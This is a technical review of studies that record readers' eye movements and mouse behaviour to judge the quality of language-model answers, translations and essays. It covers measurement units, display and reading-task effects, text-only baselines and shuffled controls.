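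EyeScore was highly reliable but still favoured people whose first language was closer to English, because a consistent bias makes a score more repeatable. Frenkel and colleagues developed a correction that largely removed the bias, but they could detect it only because the readers had also taken ordinary language tests. An evaluator who uses a measure of text quality with new readers needs a similar outside check, which means asking some of those readers to judge the texts.

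## Choosing the measure, the unit and the reading task

Three research groups have recorded people reading language models' answers and compared the recordings with judgements of the answers. Their results seem to conflict. In the first study, readers spent less time per word on the better answers. In the second, they spent more time per pixel on the better texts but less time in total. In the third, they spent more time on the answers they preferred. The groups measured different things, divided them by different quantities and gave readers different tasks, and these differences can explain most of the conflict.

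### OASST-ETC: less time per word

In the OASST-ETC experiment, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues had 24 readers choose between pairs of answers. They showed the two answers one after the other, and the answers averaged 58 words.

The researchers averaged each of three measures over the words of each answer and compared the better answer in each pair with the worse one. They then repeated the comparison with simulated gaze, which is reading measures that a program predicts from the text alone. The table gives each difference as d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A negative value means the measure was lower for the better answer, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

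| Average per word | Real gaze, all 326 pairs | Real gaze, 107 unanimous pairs | Simulated gaze, all pairs | Simulated gaze, unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | −0.20* | −0.26* | −0.12* | −0.09 |
| First fixation duration | −0.18* | −0.20* | −0.22* | −0.19 |
| Number of fixations | −0.17* | −0.25* | −0.06 | −0.01 |

A d of −0.20 is small. If the differences follow a bell curve, the better answer took less time per word in about 58% of pairs.

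The better answers were also longer, with a d of 3.37. This figure is not comparable with the 0.20, because the researchers calculated the 3.37 from the 24 readers' averages, each covering about 30 pairs, and the 0.20 from single pairs. Averaging removes most of the variation, which makes d larger. The better answers also had slightly longer words, so word length cannot explain why they took less time per word.

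The simulation includes no reader's reaction to the answers, so any difference in simulated gaze must come from the text. Across all pairs, the differences in total reading time and first fixation duration also appeared in the simulated data, but the difference in number of fixations did not. In the unanimous pairs, no simulated difference was significant, but the difference in first fixation duration was almost as large as in the real data and may have missed significance only because there were fewer pairs.

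The wording is therefore enough to explain the shorter first fixations on better answers. The lower number of fixations is more likely to be a reaction to quality, but the simulation is weak evidence for that. Its program learned from only 800 sentences, none of them read by people judging answers, so it may have missed features of the text that affect real readers.

In this comparison, the "better" answer is the one that volunteers ranked higher in the original dataset. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' readers agreed with the volunteers' ranking in only 58% of trials, when guessing would give 50%. In one group of three readers, agreement was 42%. The experiment therefore compares answers the volunteers ranked higher with answers they ranked lower, and the reader often preferred the lower-ranked one.

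### GREAT: more time per pixel, less time in total

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, recorded the eye movements of 38 L2 readers of English for the GREAT dataset. The 39 texts averaged 65 words and came from MT-Bench, a public collection of chatbot answers with human preferences. Participants read two texts one after the other, then saw both together and marked which they preferred and how strongly. After cleaning, 487 pairs of readings remained.

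In the main analysis, the researchers predicted each text's MT-Bench label from one measure at a time. They call their models linear, but their plotted curves fit the coefficients only if the coefficients are changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a text had the top label. The fourth column of the table converts the coefficients on that assumption.

| Measure | Predicted for better texts | Coefficient (standard error) | Effect on the odds of the top label | Variance explained |
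|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per pixel (log) | Lower | +0.885 (0.147) | Doubling the time multiplies them by 1.85 | 6.4% |
| Regressions per text | Higher | +0.015 (0.004) | Ten more multiply them by 1.16 | 3.3% |
| Total fixation time (log) | Lower | −0.519 (0.148) | Doubling the time multiplies them by 0.70 | 1.3% |
| Total surprisal of the text | No stated prediction | +0.027 (0.003) | Ten units more multiply them by 1.31 | 6.2% |

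In the first row, readers spent more time per pixel on better texts. The researchers had predicted less time, as a sign of smooth reading, but still reported that the result supported their hypothesis because longer looks could show engagement. By that reasoning, either more or less time would have counted as support.

The three eye measures together explained 9.9% of the variance in the labels, and adding surprisal raised this to 11.9%. On held-out data, surprisal alone had a correlation of 0.308 with the labels and explained 9.2% of the variance. The eye measures alone had a correlation of 0.229 and explained 8.2%, while surprisal and the eye measures together had a correlation of 0.337 and explained 12.5%.

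He and colleagues also trained a small reward model to predict the readers' preferences. With the text alone, it picked the preferred text in 60.1% of the pairs where readers had a strong preference. Adding time per pixel and total fixation time raised this to 63.9% (p = 0.046), the best result from the four combinations they tried. Strong preferences made up about 30% of the data, or roughly 146 pairs, so the gain amounts to five or six pairs. When they trained the model on all pairs, including weak preferences and ties, the best combination raised accuracy only from 50.5% to 51.7%.

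These results have two weaknesses besides their size. The statistical models allow for differences among readers and among the language models that wrote the texts, but not among the texts themselves. They therefore treat many readings of the same 39 texts as separate evidence about quality, so a quirk of a few texts could produce a small p-value. The number of regressions is also suspiciously high. The average text had 109 saccades, of which 48 (44%) went backwards, compared with Rayner's figure of 10–15% for skilled readers. Reading in a second language may account for part of the gap, but jitter in a 60 Hz recording could also look like small backward movements.

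### IFLLM: more time and further reading

For IFLLM, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, 2026) recorded online workers at home. Each worker chose a topic they wanted to know more about from a list of Wikipedia titles and asked language models at least three questions about it. In the comparison task, two models' answers appeared side by side, and the worker had to say which was better before asking the next question. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and the worker's gaze, which it estimated from their webcam. The final dataset has 59 workers.

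On average, the workers paid most attention to the early part of an answer. They reached the end of short answers quickly and then went back over them, but moved through long answers more slowly. Mouse position was a poor indicator of where they were looking in short answers, but it followed their gaze closely in longer ones because they had to place the mouse in the text box to scroll. Individual workers varied widely. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and a few barely read the answer.

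The researchers then trained programs to predict which answer a worker preferred in 695 comparisons.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only, three trained language models | 55–56% |
| Gaze, mouse and text, selected features | 64.2% |
| The same without gaze | 62.7% |
| The same without the mouse | 60.9% |
| Gaze, mouse and text, all features | 60.7% |

The main result, a rise in accuracy from 55% to 64%, probably overstates the gain, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the program. Without that selection, accuracy was 60.7%, still better than the text-only models. Gaze added 1.5 percentage points beyond the mouse, or about 10 of the 695 comparisons, and the mouse added 3.3 points beyond gaze. The researchers also trained language models on these predictions.

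Time-based features were among the most useful, which Chang and colleagues attribute to people spending longer on answers they like. People were also more likely to prefer an answer if they had read further into it, measured by the position of the last character they looked at, although this effect levelled off at both ends. A person who finishes a 300-word answer gets a higher value than one who finishes a 100-word answer, so part of this effect could be a preference for longer answers. The program also received the share of the answer that the person had read, which does not have this problem.

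| | OASST-ETC | GREAT | IFLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 24, highly proficient in English | 38 L2 readers | 59 online workers |
| Recording | 60 Hz tracker | 60 Hz tracker | Webcam and mouse |
| Display | One after the other | One after the other | Side by side |
| Purpose of reading | To judge | To judge | To learn about a chosen topic and to judge |
| Source of the labels | The dataset's volunteers | MT-Bench for the main analysis, the readers for the reward model | The readers |
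| Time on better or preferred answers | Less per word | More per pixel, less per text | More per answer |

### How the unit can reverse the result

The total time on a text is the number of words times the average time per word, counting skipped words as zero. A better answer can therefore take more time in total but less time per word if it is longer. The following figures are illustrative.

| | Better answer | Worse answer |
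|---|---|---|
| Words | 60 | 50 |
| Time per word (s) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Total time (s) | 30 | 27.5 |

The better answer is 20% longer, and readers spend 9% less time on each word, so they spend 9% more time on it in total. From these data, one researcher could correctly report that people spend less time on good answers, measured per word, and another that they spend more, measured per answer. The results of OASST-ETC and IFLLM differ in this way, so they need not conflict.

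Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, found such a reversal in 496 pairs of texts, each made up of a human-written article and a language model's rewrite with the same information. A program trained on eye-tracking data predicted that readers would spend slightly less time in total on the rewrites but more time per word. The rewrites were shorter, and their words were longer and rarer. The times were predicted, not measured, but the arithmetic would be the same for real readers.

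Time "per word" can mean time per word read or time per word of the answer. Suppose a reader spends 0.55 seconds per word on the worse of two answers and gives up after 30 of its 50 words. The total is 16.5 seconds, or 0.55 seconds per word read but only 0.33 seconds per word of the answer. The better answer, which the reader finished, took 0.50 seconds per word by either definition, so it looks faster by the first and slower by the second. Evaluators who study whether people abandon an answer should record how far each person read as a separate measure.

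Dividing by the number of words does not fully remove the effect of length either. A more general model is

log(total time) = a + b × log(words) + c × quality

Time per word assumes that b is 1, so that a text twice as long takes twice as long to read. Total time without a correction assumes that b is 0. Suppose every text takes a reader 5 seconds to start and finish, plus 0.25 seconds per word. A 50-word text then takes 17.5 seconds, or 0.35 seconds per word, and an 80-word text takes 25 seconds, or 0.31 seconds per word. The longer text takes more time in total but less per word, and both differences come from length, not quality.

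This could also explain the remaining conflict between less time per word in OASST-ETC and more time per pixel in GREAT. Both studies asked people to judge texts of similar length, shown one after the other. In GREAT, the average text took 21.4 seconds at 1.9 ms per pixel, which implies about 11,000 pixels, or 170 per word. That is roughly the width of a word in the large type that He and colleagues used, so time per pixel is probably close to time per letter. If so, better texts can take less time in total but more per pixel only if they are shorter.

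In OASST-ETC the better answers were longer, and in GREAT they seem to have been shorter. If people spend less time per word on longer texts, length alone would produce both results, without any effect of quality. This is a hypothesis, and one result from GREAT counts against it, because total surprisal normally grows with length and was higher for the better texts. A table of word counts by label would show whether the better texts were in fact shorter.

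### Sequential or side-by-side display

When two answers are on the screen together, readers can go back and forth between them, and the time on each includes the time spent choosing. Research on images shows how this can lengthen the time on the preferred option. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people chose between two AI-generated images in 1,800 trials. They looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds on average and at the other for 2.13.

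Most or all of that difference may have arisen at the very end. Until about a second before people pressed the key, they divided their gaze evenly. It then shifted towards the image they were about to choose, which held about 80% of their gaze by the time they pressed. If the share rises steadily from 50% to 80% over one second, it averages 65%, and the chosen image gains 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 seconds on the other. That is more than the whole difference of 0.17 seconds. (The true gain is smaller if people also look at the prompt during that second.)

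A program predicted the choices with 75% accuracy when given the location of the last fixation, and with 68% without it. Papadopoulos and colleagues take the 68% as a sign that the preference shows throughout the trial. But the total looking times in that version still include the last second, so the shift just before the key press could also account for part of the 68%.

People comparing texts also return more often to the one they choose. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes PreferRead, a dataset for which 300 people compared pairs of answers shown on one screen. The text was blurred until participants moved the mouse over it, so the recordings approximate reading without an eye tracker. Participants returned to the answer they chose in 38.4% of cases and to the rejected one in 25.4%. Of those who reread anything, 74% went back to their chosen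 answer last. The researchers suggest that this was a final check before submitting.

Readers comparing two answers side by side may therefore spend more time on the one they prefer because they are deciding between them, not because of how it reads. The extra time is useful for predicting their upcoming choice, as in IFLLM, but less useful for evaluating an answer read on its own, because no choice is involved.

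In the PreferRead data, more rereading was associated with more agreement among the people judging a pair, but longer reading times per word were associated with less. de Langis and colleagues interpret the long times as a sign of uncertainty. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that uncertain people switched between images more often, at 0.38 switches per second compared with 0.31 for confident people. These measures may be more useful for finding unreliable judgements than for finding good texts.

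The way texts were displayed cannot explain all the differences between studies, since OASST-ETC and GREAT both showed one text at a time but got conflicting results for time per unit of text. A direct test would show the same pairs side by side to some readers and one at a time to others, which none of these studies did.

### Position on the screen

In IFLLM, people read the left answer faster than the right one. They looked mostly at the opening words of the right answer, but at the end of the first line and the start of the next ones in the left answer. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the layout. A webcam that tends to misplace gaze towards the middle of the screen could produce the same pattern, because the left answer's lines end near the middle and the right answer's lines begin there.

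The website assigned language models to the two boxes at random, so position should not have favoured any model. Position still adds noise, because part of the difference in time between two answers comes from which box each one was in.

On pages where position is fixed, its effect can outweigh all others. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, recorded 36 people using imitation Google results pages with an AI-generated summary at the top. Over the whole experiment, participants spent an average of 340 seconds looking at the part of the pages visible without scrolling and 82 seconds on the rest, although the visible part was 44% of the page. Individual fixations averaged 232 ms in both parts. An evaluator would therefore find a fourfold difference in total fixation time but none in average fixation duration.

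Dividing by the number of words did not remove the effect. The AI summary received 170 ms per word, the first search result 100, the second 70 and the third 55. Since the summary was always at the top, we cannot tell from these data whether people looked at it for its content or its position. The ten search results together received 34 ms per word, less than any one of them received on its own. The averages for single results probably leave out people who never looked at that result, while the average for the whole region includes the parts they ignored.

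Sequential display has a similar problem, because two answers to the same question usually share some content, so the first prepares the reader for the second. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) summarises earlier research which found that people have shorter reading times and longer saccades when they read a text for the second time. Partial overlap between two answers should have some of the same effect.

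### Reading to judge or to learn

A reader's purpose changes most reading measures even when the text stays the same. Strukelj and Niehorster (2018) asked people to read single pages normally, read them thoroughly, skim them or check their spelling. Compared with normal readers, thorough readers took longer in total, reread more and understood more, while skimmers made shorter fixations, skipped more words, took less time and understood less. A long total time can therefore result from the instructions alone.

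A reader's purpose also changes which parts of a text they spend time on. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* cites research that attributes differences between information seeking and ordinary reading, like those in OneStop, to whether a passage is relevant to what the reader is looking for. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) describes programs built to tell from eye movements alone whether someone was looking for particular information or reading to understand the text. Readers with a question may spend little time on a well-written paragraph because it is irrelevant to that question.

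Someone looking for a fact can also stop as soon as they find it. In Allawati and colleagues' experiment, people spent less time on the ordinary search results when they rated them as more relevant. The within-person correlation was −0.33 for these results and −0.11 for the AI summary. In IFLLM, where people had chosen a topic to learn about, they tended to spend more time on what they preferred. The two studies differ in many other ways, but a useful page can plausibly shorten a search and lengthen a study session.

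People who read to judge a text may read in yet another way. They can stop at an answer's first serious mistake and reject it, or read a plausible answer twice to look for mistakes. In PreferRead, they were especially likely to skip the later parts of answers. The readers in OASST-ETC and GREAT also knew they would have to judge each text, so their reading times may not apply to people who only want an answer.

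IFLLM comes closer to ordinary use because the workers chose their own topics, but it does not separate reading to learn from reading to judge. The workers had to compare the answers before they could ask another question, and the website required them to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic. To separate the two purposes, an experimenter would give the same answers to two groups. One group would read to choose between the answers, and the other to use the information, for example to answer a question. The second group could judge the answers afterwards, without having expected to.

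### Whose judgement the measure predicts

Readers may respond to their own opinion of an answer or to properties that most people like, such as clear wording. Which one a study can detect depends on the source of its labels. IFLLM used each reader's own preference. OASST-ETC used the volunteers' ranking. GREAT's main analysis used MT-Bench labels, and its readers agreed with them 80% of the time.

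A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that reading time depends only on the reader's own preference, and that the difference between the answer a reader prefers and the other has size D. With labels that match the reader's preference in 58% of trials, the difference points the right way in those trials and the wrong way in the other 42%:

observed difference = 0.58 × D − 0.42 × D = 0.16 × D

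To produce the observed 0.20 in OASST-ETC, D would have to be 0.20 / 0.16 = 1.25 standard deviations, a very large effect for a reading measure. The difference more likely reflects something in the answers that the volunteers had ranked higher. In support of this, the simulated gaze reproduced part of the difference without drawing on any reader's opinion.

In GREAT, the same calculation gives about 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 (treating ties like other labels), so a real effect of the reader's own preference would shrink by less than half. Even so, the regressions test whether eye movements reveal which texts other people liked, while the reward model tests whether they reveal what this reader liked, so a good result on one is not evidence for the other.

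Evaluators need the reader's own judgement as the label if they want to personalise answers. To rank texts for a whole audience, they can use other people's judgements, but should report how often the recorded readers agreed with those judgements.

### Deciding in advance

Evaluators who try every available measure and unit are likely to get a false finding. For example, four measures, three units and two sources of labels give 24 analyses. If no measure were related to quality and the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The chance is smaller when the measures are related to each other, but it stays well above 5%.

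The question should determine the choice. The following pairings are a judgement based on the evidence so far.

| Question | Measure and unit | Reading task |
|---|---|---|
| Which words or sentences cause trouble? | Go-past time per word, with the expected time subtracted | Reading to understand, with questions afterwards |
| Which version of the same content is easier? | Total reading time per text, along with comprehension | Reading to understand, each person seeing one version |
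| How quickly does an answer help someone? | Time until a correct response | Finding the information in order to use it |
| Do people abandon the answer? | Share of the text they read | Free reading, with no minimum time |
| Which of two answers is someone about to choose? | Share of looking time and last answer viewed | Side-by-side comparison |

Before collecting data, an evaluator should write down the following decisions.

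1. Choose one main measure and define it fully. The definition should say what the measure is divided by, how it treats skipped words and unread passages, and whether it includes time spent choosing or pressing keys.
2. State the direction of the expected result as a sign, for example "better texts will have a lower total reading time per word". If the result has the opposite sign, report that the prediction failed. An explanation that fits the new direction is a hypothesis for the next experiment.
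3. Match the texts for length if possible. Otherwise, put length into the model and let the data determine its effect. Report the number of words, the total time and the time per word for each group of texts, so that others can see whether the unit changes the sign.
4. Give readers the purpose that the intended users will have. If they also have to judge the texts, ask them only after they have finished reading, and preferably without telling them beforehand.
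5. Show one text at a time unless the decision itself is of interest. With two texts on the screen, analyse the first reading of each separately from later visits, and repeat the analysis without the last second before the choice.
6. Assign order and position at random, and check whether the result holds for texts in each place.
7. Decide whose judgement the measure should predict, and collect the recorded readers' own judgements even if the main labels come from elsewhere.
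8. Label every other combination of measure and unit as exploratory, and test any promising one on new texts and new readers.

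## Testing whether the measure adds anything to the text

To test whether a reading measure adds anything to the text, an evaluator has to predict the same judgements from the text alone and from the text plus the reader data, then compare the results.

### The test, in order

Suppose an evaluator has 200 answers, each read and rated by several people, and wants to know whether eye movements help predict the ratings.

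The evaluator first trains a text-only baseline, a program that predicts the ratings from the words of the question and answer. Its accuracy shows how much of the judgement can be predicted without recording any readers. The baseline should be a strong one, such as a language model trained on the ratings, because almost any reader data will look useful next to a weak one.

Next, the evaluator adds the reader data and trains the same program again, with equal effort spent on tuning. If the two programs differ in anything else, that difference may explain the better result. A version with only the text and the reading time is also worth training. Frenkel and colleagues used words per minute as their main baseline because it needs no eye tracker, and *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* used reading time per word for the same reason. If eye movements do no better than reading time, the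 evaluator doesn't need the eye tracker.

The evaluator then tests both programs separately on new readers and on new texts. With new readers, the training data include other people's ratings of the same answers, so even the text-only program can learn which answers people disliked. With new texts, the training data include the same readers' ratings of other answers, so a program with eye movements can learn that a certain slow reader rates everything highly. Neither shortcut works when both the reader and the text are new. A random split of the readings allows both shortcuts. All the answers to one question should also be kept together in either the training data or the test data, because they share content.

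To rank answers that nobody has judged, an evaluator needs the program to work on new texts, and usually on new readers too.

The last step is to repeat the training with reader data that can't contain the signal. There are several ways to do this, and each removes something different.

- **Swapping recordings between texts, within each reader,** keeps the reader's habits but breaks the link to the text. Any gain that survives comes from knowing who the reader is.
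- **Swapping recordings between readers of the same text** keeps what the text does to readers in general. Any gain that survives does not depend on the individual reader.
- **Replacing the recordings with random numbers** of the same average and spread keeps only the extra inputs. Any gain that survives comes from the way the program trains.

Suppose, for illustration, that a text-only program picks the better of two answers 60% of the time, and adding eye movements raises this to 64%. Replacing the eye movements with random numbers gives 60%, swapping recordings between texts gives 60.5%, and swapping them between readers gives 63%. Most of the gain then comes from reactions that readers share. This makes the recordings useful for ranking texts for an audience, although a better text-only program might have predicted those reactions. The recordings are less useful for learning what one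 reader prefers, because a reader's own recordings add only one percentage point over another reader's.

A single shuffle can do well or badly by luck, so the evaluator should repeat the shuffle, retraining each time, and count how often the shuffled data do as well as the real data.

### Predicting whether a reader understood

The most careful tests of this kind predict comprehension, not quality. In *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements*, Shubi, Meiri and colleagues (2024) tried to predict from a person's eye movements over a paragraph whether they would answer a question about it correctly. They used OneStop's 19,440 answers from 360 readers to questions about 162 paragraphs, with three possible questions per paragraph. To their knowledge, no one had previously compared predictions of comprehension from eye movements with a text-only baseline.

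The programs were scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of correct answers that a program identifies and the percentage of wrong answers that it identifies. In ordinary reading, people answered 81% of the questions correctly, so a program that always predicted a correct answer would be right 81% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

The text-only baseline was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The table compares it with the best of eight programs that used eye movements.

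| Balanced accuracy (%) | New readers | New texts | Both new | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading, text only | 63.1 | 54.8 | 55.2 | 58.7 |
| Ordinary reading, best with eye movements | 64.1 | 55.5 | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| Question shown first, text only | 63.1 | 51.8 | 50.5 | 57.1 |
| Question shown first, best with eye movements | 63.8 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 58.0 |

Overall, eye movements added 0.5 percentage points in ordinary reading and 0.9 when people knew the question beforehand. These figures are on the high side, because they come from the best program in each column, which is not always the same one. The researchers compared their own programs, in four versions, with the baseline 32 times. Two of the differences were significant at the 5% level, and chance would produce one or two. The larger differences in the "both new" column rest on about a tenth of the data, and none of them was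 significant.

The baseline did much better on new readers than on new texts. For new readers, its training data included other people's answers to the same questions, so it could learn which questions were hard. Someone who tested only on new readers, without this baseline, could have reported 64% as evidence that eye movements reveal comprehension.

The evidence for eye movements was firmer in a harder version of the task, predicting which of four answers a person would choose. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On new texts, the text-only baseline was at or near that level, while the best programs with eye movements reached 29.4% in ordinary reading and 30.3% when people saw the question first. On new readers, the baseline was more accurate than all of them. Eye movements therefore helped where the text-only program had the least information, which is also where someone evaluating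 new texts would need help.

*EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025) turned this procedure into a public benchmark. It covers seven prediction tasks in six datasets, tests every program on new readers, new texts and both at once, and includes text-only and reading-speed baselines. Its main score for yes-or-no tasks is the AUROC, the chance, in percent, that a program ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing scores 50. The table shows EyeBench results averaged over the test splits.

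| What the program predicts | Text only | Reading speed | Best with eye movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (OneStop) | 61.1 | 49.6 | 62.9 |
| Correct answer (SB-SAT) | 55.9 | 50.8 | 57.4 |
| Correct answer (PoTeC, in German) | 56.3 | 51.9 | 59.0 |
| Correct judgement of a claim | 58.8 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
| Whether the reader is an expert | 62.0 | 60.4 | 64.5 |
| Whether the reader has dyslexia | 50.1 | 56.6 | 83.4 |

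Adding eye movements improved predictions of whether someone would answer correctly by 1.5 to 2.7 points, but did not improve predictions of whether they would judge a claim correctly. The gains were larger for traits of the reader. Eye movements raised the score for detecting dyslexia from chance to 83.4 and cut the error in predicting a person's vocabulary score from 12.5 to 10.1 points on a 100-point scale. In these datasets, eye movements are much better evidence of a reader's traits than of how well a text worked for that reader.

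One EyeBench task is similar to predicting judged quality. Readers of SB-SAT rated how difficult each text was, and the programs predicted those ratings. Always predicting the average rating gave an error of 0.73, the text-only program gave 0.72, and the best program that used eye movements gave 0.71.

The separate tests show how unstable such results are when there are few texts. SB-SAT has 95 readers but only 22 pages of text. In EyeBench's *SBSAT RC* results, the text-only program scored 67.1 on new readers and 43.7 on new texts, which is worse than guessing. The same program had scored 62.8 on another set of unseen texts, which the researchers used to choose settings. With so few texts, what a program learns about difficult passages may lead to wrong predictions on new ones. In EyeBench's *PoTeC RC* results, the text-only program also fell, from 62.5 on new readers to 48.2 on new texts,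 while a simple regression on a reader's average eye-movement measures reached 55.9 on new texts. Recording more people on the same few texts would not have made the new-text results much more reliable.

In *LEXIC*, Lee, Go and colleagues (July 2026) predict correct answers from the sequence of fixations together with the length and frequency of each fixated word. Their program has about 42,000 adjustable numbers, a three-thousandth of the number in the version of RoBERTa they measured, and takes 1.4 ms per paragraph on a laptop. On OneStop, its AUROC was 52.9 on new texts and 55.4 on new readers, a clear improvement on an older program that used only fixations and pupil size and scored 49.6 on both.

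LEXIC scored 54.2 over all the test data, lower than the 61.1 that EyeBench's text-only program scored on the same splits. Part of LEXIC's success also comes from the words, since its score on new readers fell from 55.4 to 52.1 without word length and frequency. LEXIC shows that comprehension can be predicted on a reader's own device with little computation, but it doesn't show that eye movements add information beyond what is in the text.

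### What a shuffled control can miss

A shuffled control is easy to misinterpret, as an experiment on lasting comprehension shows. In *Going Deep and Far*, Caruso, Peacock and colleagues had 147 students read five texts of about 1,000 words on research methods. The students answered questions about facts and inferences during each text, after it, after all five, and at least a week later. As a control, the researchers shuffled each student's comprehension scores among the pages that student had read.

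The programs with real data beat the shuffled ones at every stage except just after each text. On factual questions asked a week later, they scored 0.75, while guessing and a baseline that used reading rate, text order and the eye tracker's calibration error both scored 0.68. On inference questions, the programs scored 0.71, the baseline 0.65 and guessing 0.64. Eye movements thus predicted what people would remember a week later, which reading rate barely did.

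But this shuffle separates the student's reading of a page from the student's score, and it also separates the page from the difficulty of its questions. If some pages are hard, students will read them differently and also answer more questions about them wrongly. A program could then beat the shuffled control by recognising hard pages, which a text-only program might also do. Caruso and colleagues left out information about the text and the questions because they wanted to study the link between gaze and comprehension, not build the best predictor. To show incremental validity, an evaluator needs either a text-only baseline in addition to this shuffle or a shuffle between readers of the same page.

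Calibration error was also among the most useful features in the programs that used eye movements. The researchers suggest that restless eyes before reading may be a sign of a wandering mind. Calibration error should still be treated with caution, because it describes the recording more than the reading and may not work as a feature with another tracker.

### Machine translation

Translation researchers tested eye movements as a measure of quality long before anyone recorded people reading chatbots' answers. *Eye Tracking as an Automatic MT Evaluation Technique* (Doherty, O'Brien and Carl, 2010) used 50 machine-translated French sentences, 25 that human judges had rated among the best and 25 among the worst. Ten native speakers read them for comprehension without seeing the originals or knowing about the ratings.

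Readers spent 45% longer on the bad sentences, at 7.4 seconds compared with 5.1. Quality correlated at −0.46 with total gaze time and −0.47 with the number of fixations. Average fixation duration and pupil size hardly differed between good and bad sentences. Some bad sentences were longer, so the researchers also divided gaze time by the number of characters. Of the 23 sentences with above-average gaze time per character, 15 were bad. Labelling those 23 sentences bad and the rest good would be right for 32 of the 50, or 64%. The relationship is probably weaker in ordinary text, because the sample left out all the middling sentences.

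The experiment did not test how well the text alone predicted the ratings. Sajjad, Guzmán and colleagues (2016) came closer to the full test in *Eyes Don’t Lie*. They chose the best and worst English translations of each of 60 Spanish sentences. Six evaluators saw each translation beside a correct reference translation and scored it from 0 to 100, while a 30 Hz tracker recorded their eyes. The researchers then trained a program to predict which of two translations an evaluator had scored higher, and tested it on new sentences but the same evaluators.

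Their baseline was BLEU, an automatic score based on the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. They measured success as correct predictions minus wrong ones, divided by the total. The last column shows this score converted to the share of pairs put in the right order.

| Information used | Score | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's score for the translation | 0.17 | 59% |
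| Best combination of eye jumps | 0.27 | 64% |
| BLEU | 0.34 | 67% |
| BLEU and eye movements | 0.42 | 71% |

Eye movements alone did worse than BLEU, but adding them to BLEU improved the result by 4 percentage points, or about 14 of the 360 pairs. The best combination used the probability of the words in the order the eyes visited them. The gain is similar in size to those in GREAT and IFLLM. BLEU is a weak baseline, though, because it only counts matching words, and today's language models judge translations far better than either method in the table. The study had no shuffled control.

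Most later studies also found that readers spend more time on translation errors. *Eye Tracking as a Tool for Machine Translation Error Analysis* (2012) reports longer gaze times and more fixations on errors than on correct passages, with the longest gaze times on word order errors. Kasperavičienė and colleagues found the same for news articles in 2020. In 2024, Whyatt and colleagues reported that people spent more time on the poorer sentences in translated newspaper texts.

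The effect is harder to find across a whole text. Colman, Fonteyne and colleagues (2022) report in *GECO-MT* that the 2012 experiment found no overall difference between human and machine translations. They built a much larger collection to study the question. Twenty Dutch-speaking students read an entire Agatha Christie novel, alternating between a published translation and a 2019 Google Translate version in which 66% of sentences contained at least one error. The students answered 86% of the plot questions correctly after the human translation and 82% after the machine translation, a difference that was not significant. According to a later summary of the project, the machine translation was less readable.

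Readers without the original can react only to errors they can notice in the translation. The machine translated "a good yarn about old times" with the Dutch word for thread, and readers could see that this made no sense. It also turned "Come and be refreshed!" into "Come and be renewed!", which a reader might accept. Colman and colleagues counted 41% of the errors as accuracy errors, though many of those also made the text less fluent. These experiments therefore support eye movements as a measure of fluency, but none of them shows that eye movements can be used to tell whether a fluent translation is faithful.

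For literary texts, more reading effort may indicate a better translation, so a measure that counts long looks against a translation might penalise the better one. Gerrits and Guerberof Arenas (2025), in *To MT or not to MT*, recorded eight people reading a Kurt Vonnegut story in the English original or in one of three Dutch versions. Readers spent more effort on passages that call for a creative translation, most of all in the human translation and least in the machine translation. Errors had no detectable effect. Based on interviews, the researchers suggest that the extra effort went with enjoyment and immersion. Only two people read each version, so differences between versions could be differences between readers.

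### Essay grading

Fewer studies have looked at essays. In 2018 Mathias and colleagues used eye-movement recordings of 20 people reading 30 texts to predict how a reader would rate the quality of a text. Grading essays this way requires someone to read every essay with an eye tracker, which takes longer than asking the reader for a grade.

The group turned to essay grading in 2020. The survey by Mathias and colleagues describes a design that needs no new recordings. A program learns to grade whole essays and to predict eye movements on individual words at the same time, so that what it learns about reading can influence the grades. Once trained, the program needs only the essay to grade it. Barrett and colleagues had used the same approach in 2018 to raise a score for detecting hate speech from 74.2 to 75.6 and one for recognising sentiment from 49.7 to 52.6.

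A program that learns to predict eye movements while learning to grade essays especially needs a control trained on shuffled eye movements. Learning a second task can improve its grading simply by making it harder to memorise the training examples. If grading improves as much with shuffled eye movements as with real ones, the improvement didn't come from how people read the essays. A larger gain with real eye movements would show that they help train the grader, but not that a particular essay made anyone read differently.

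### When eyes and ratings disagree

All these tests treat people's judgements as correct, but advocates of eye tracking can object that the judgements are poor. Sajjad and colleagues' evaluators agreed only modestly. Excluding ties, two evaluators ranked a pair of translations the same way about two-thirds of the time, even though each pair consisted of the best and worst available. People also give ratings after reading, when they may have forgotten where they struggled, whereas eye tracking records the struggle as it happens. On this view, a mismatch between the two may come from errors in the rating.

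Random errors in the recorded preferences can hide a real gain from eye movements in a small experiment, but a large enough experiment can still detect it. Suppose adding eye movements raises a program's true accuracy in choosing between two answers from 60% to 65%, but 20% of the recorded preferences are reversed at random. The program's lead over guessing, with or without eye movements, is multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, so its measured accuracy rises only from 56% to 59%. Detecting this 3-point gain takes about 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many comparisons as detecting the original 5-point gain. An evaluator who finds no gain should therefore estimate the smallest gain the experiment could reliably have detected before concluding that there is none.

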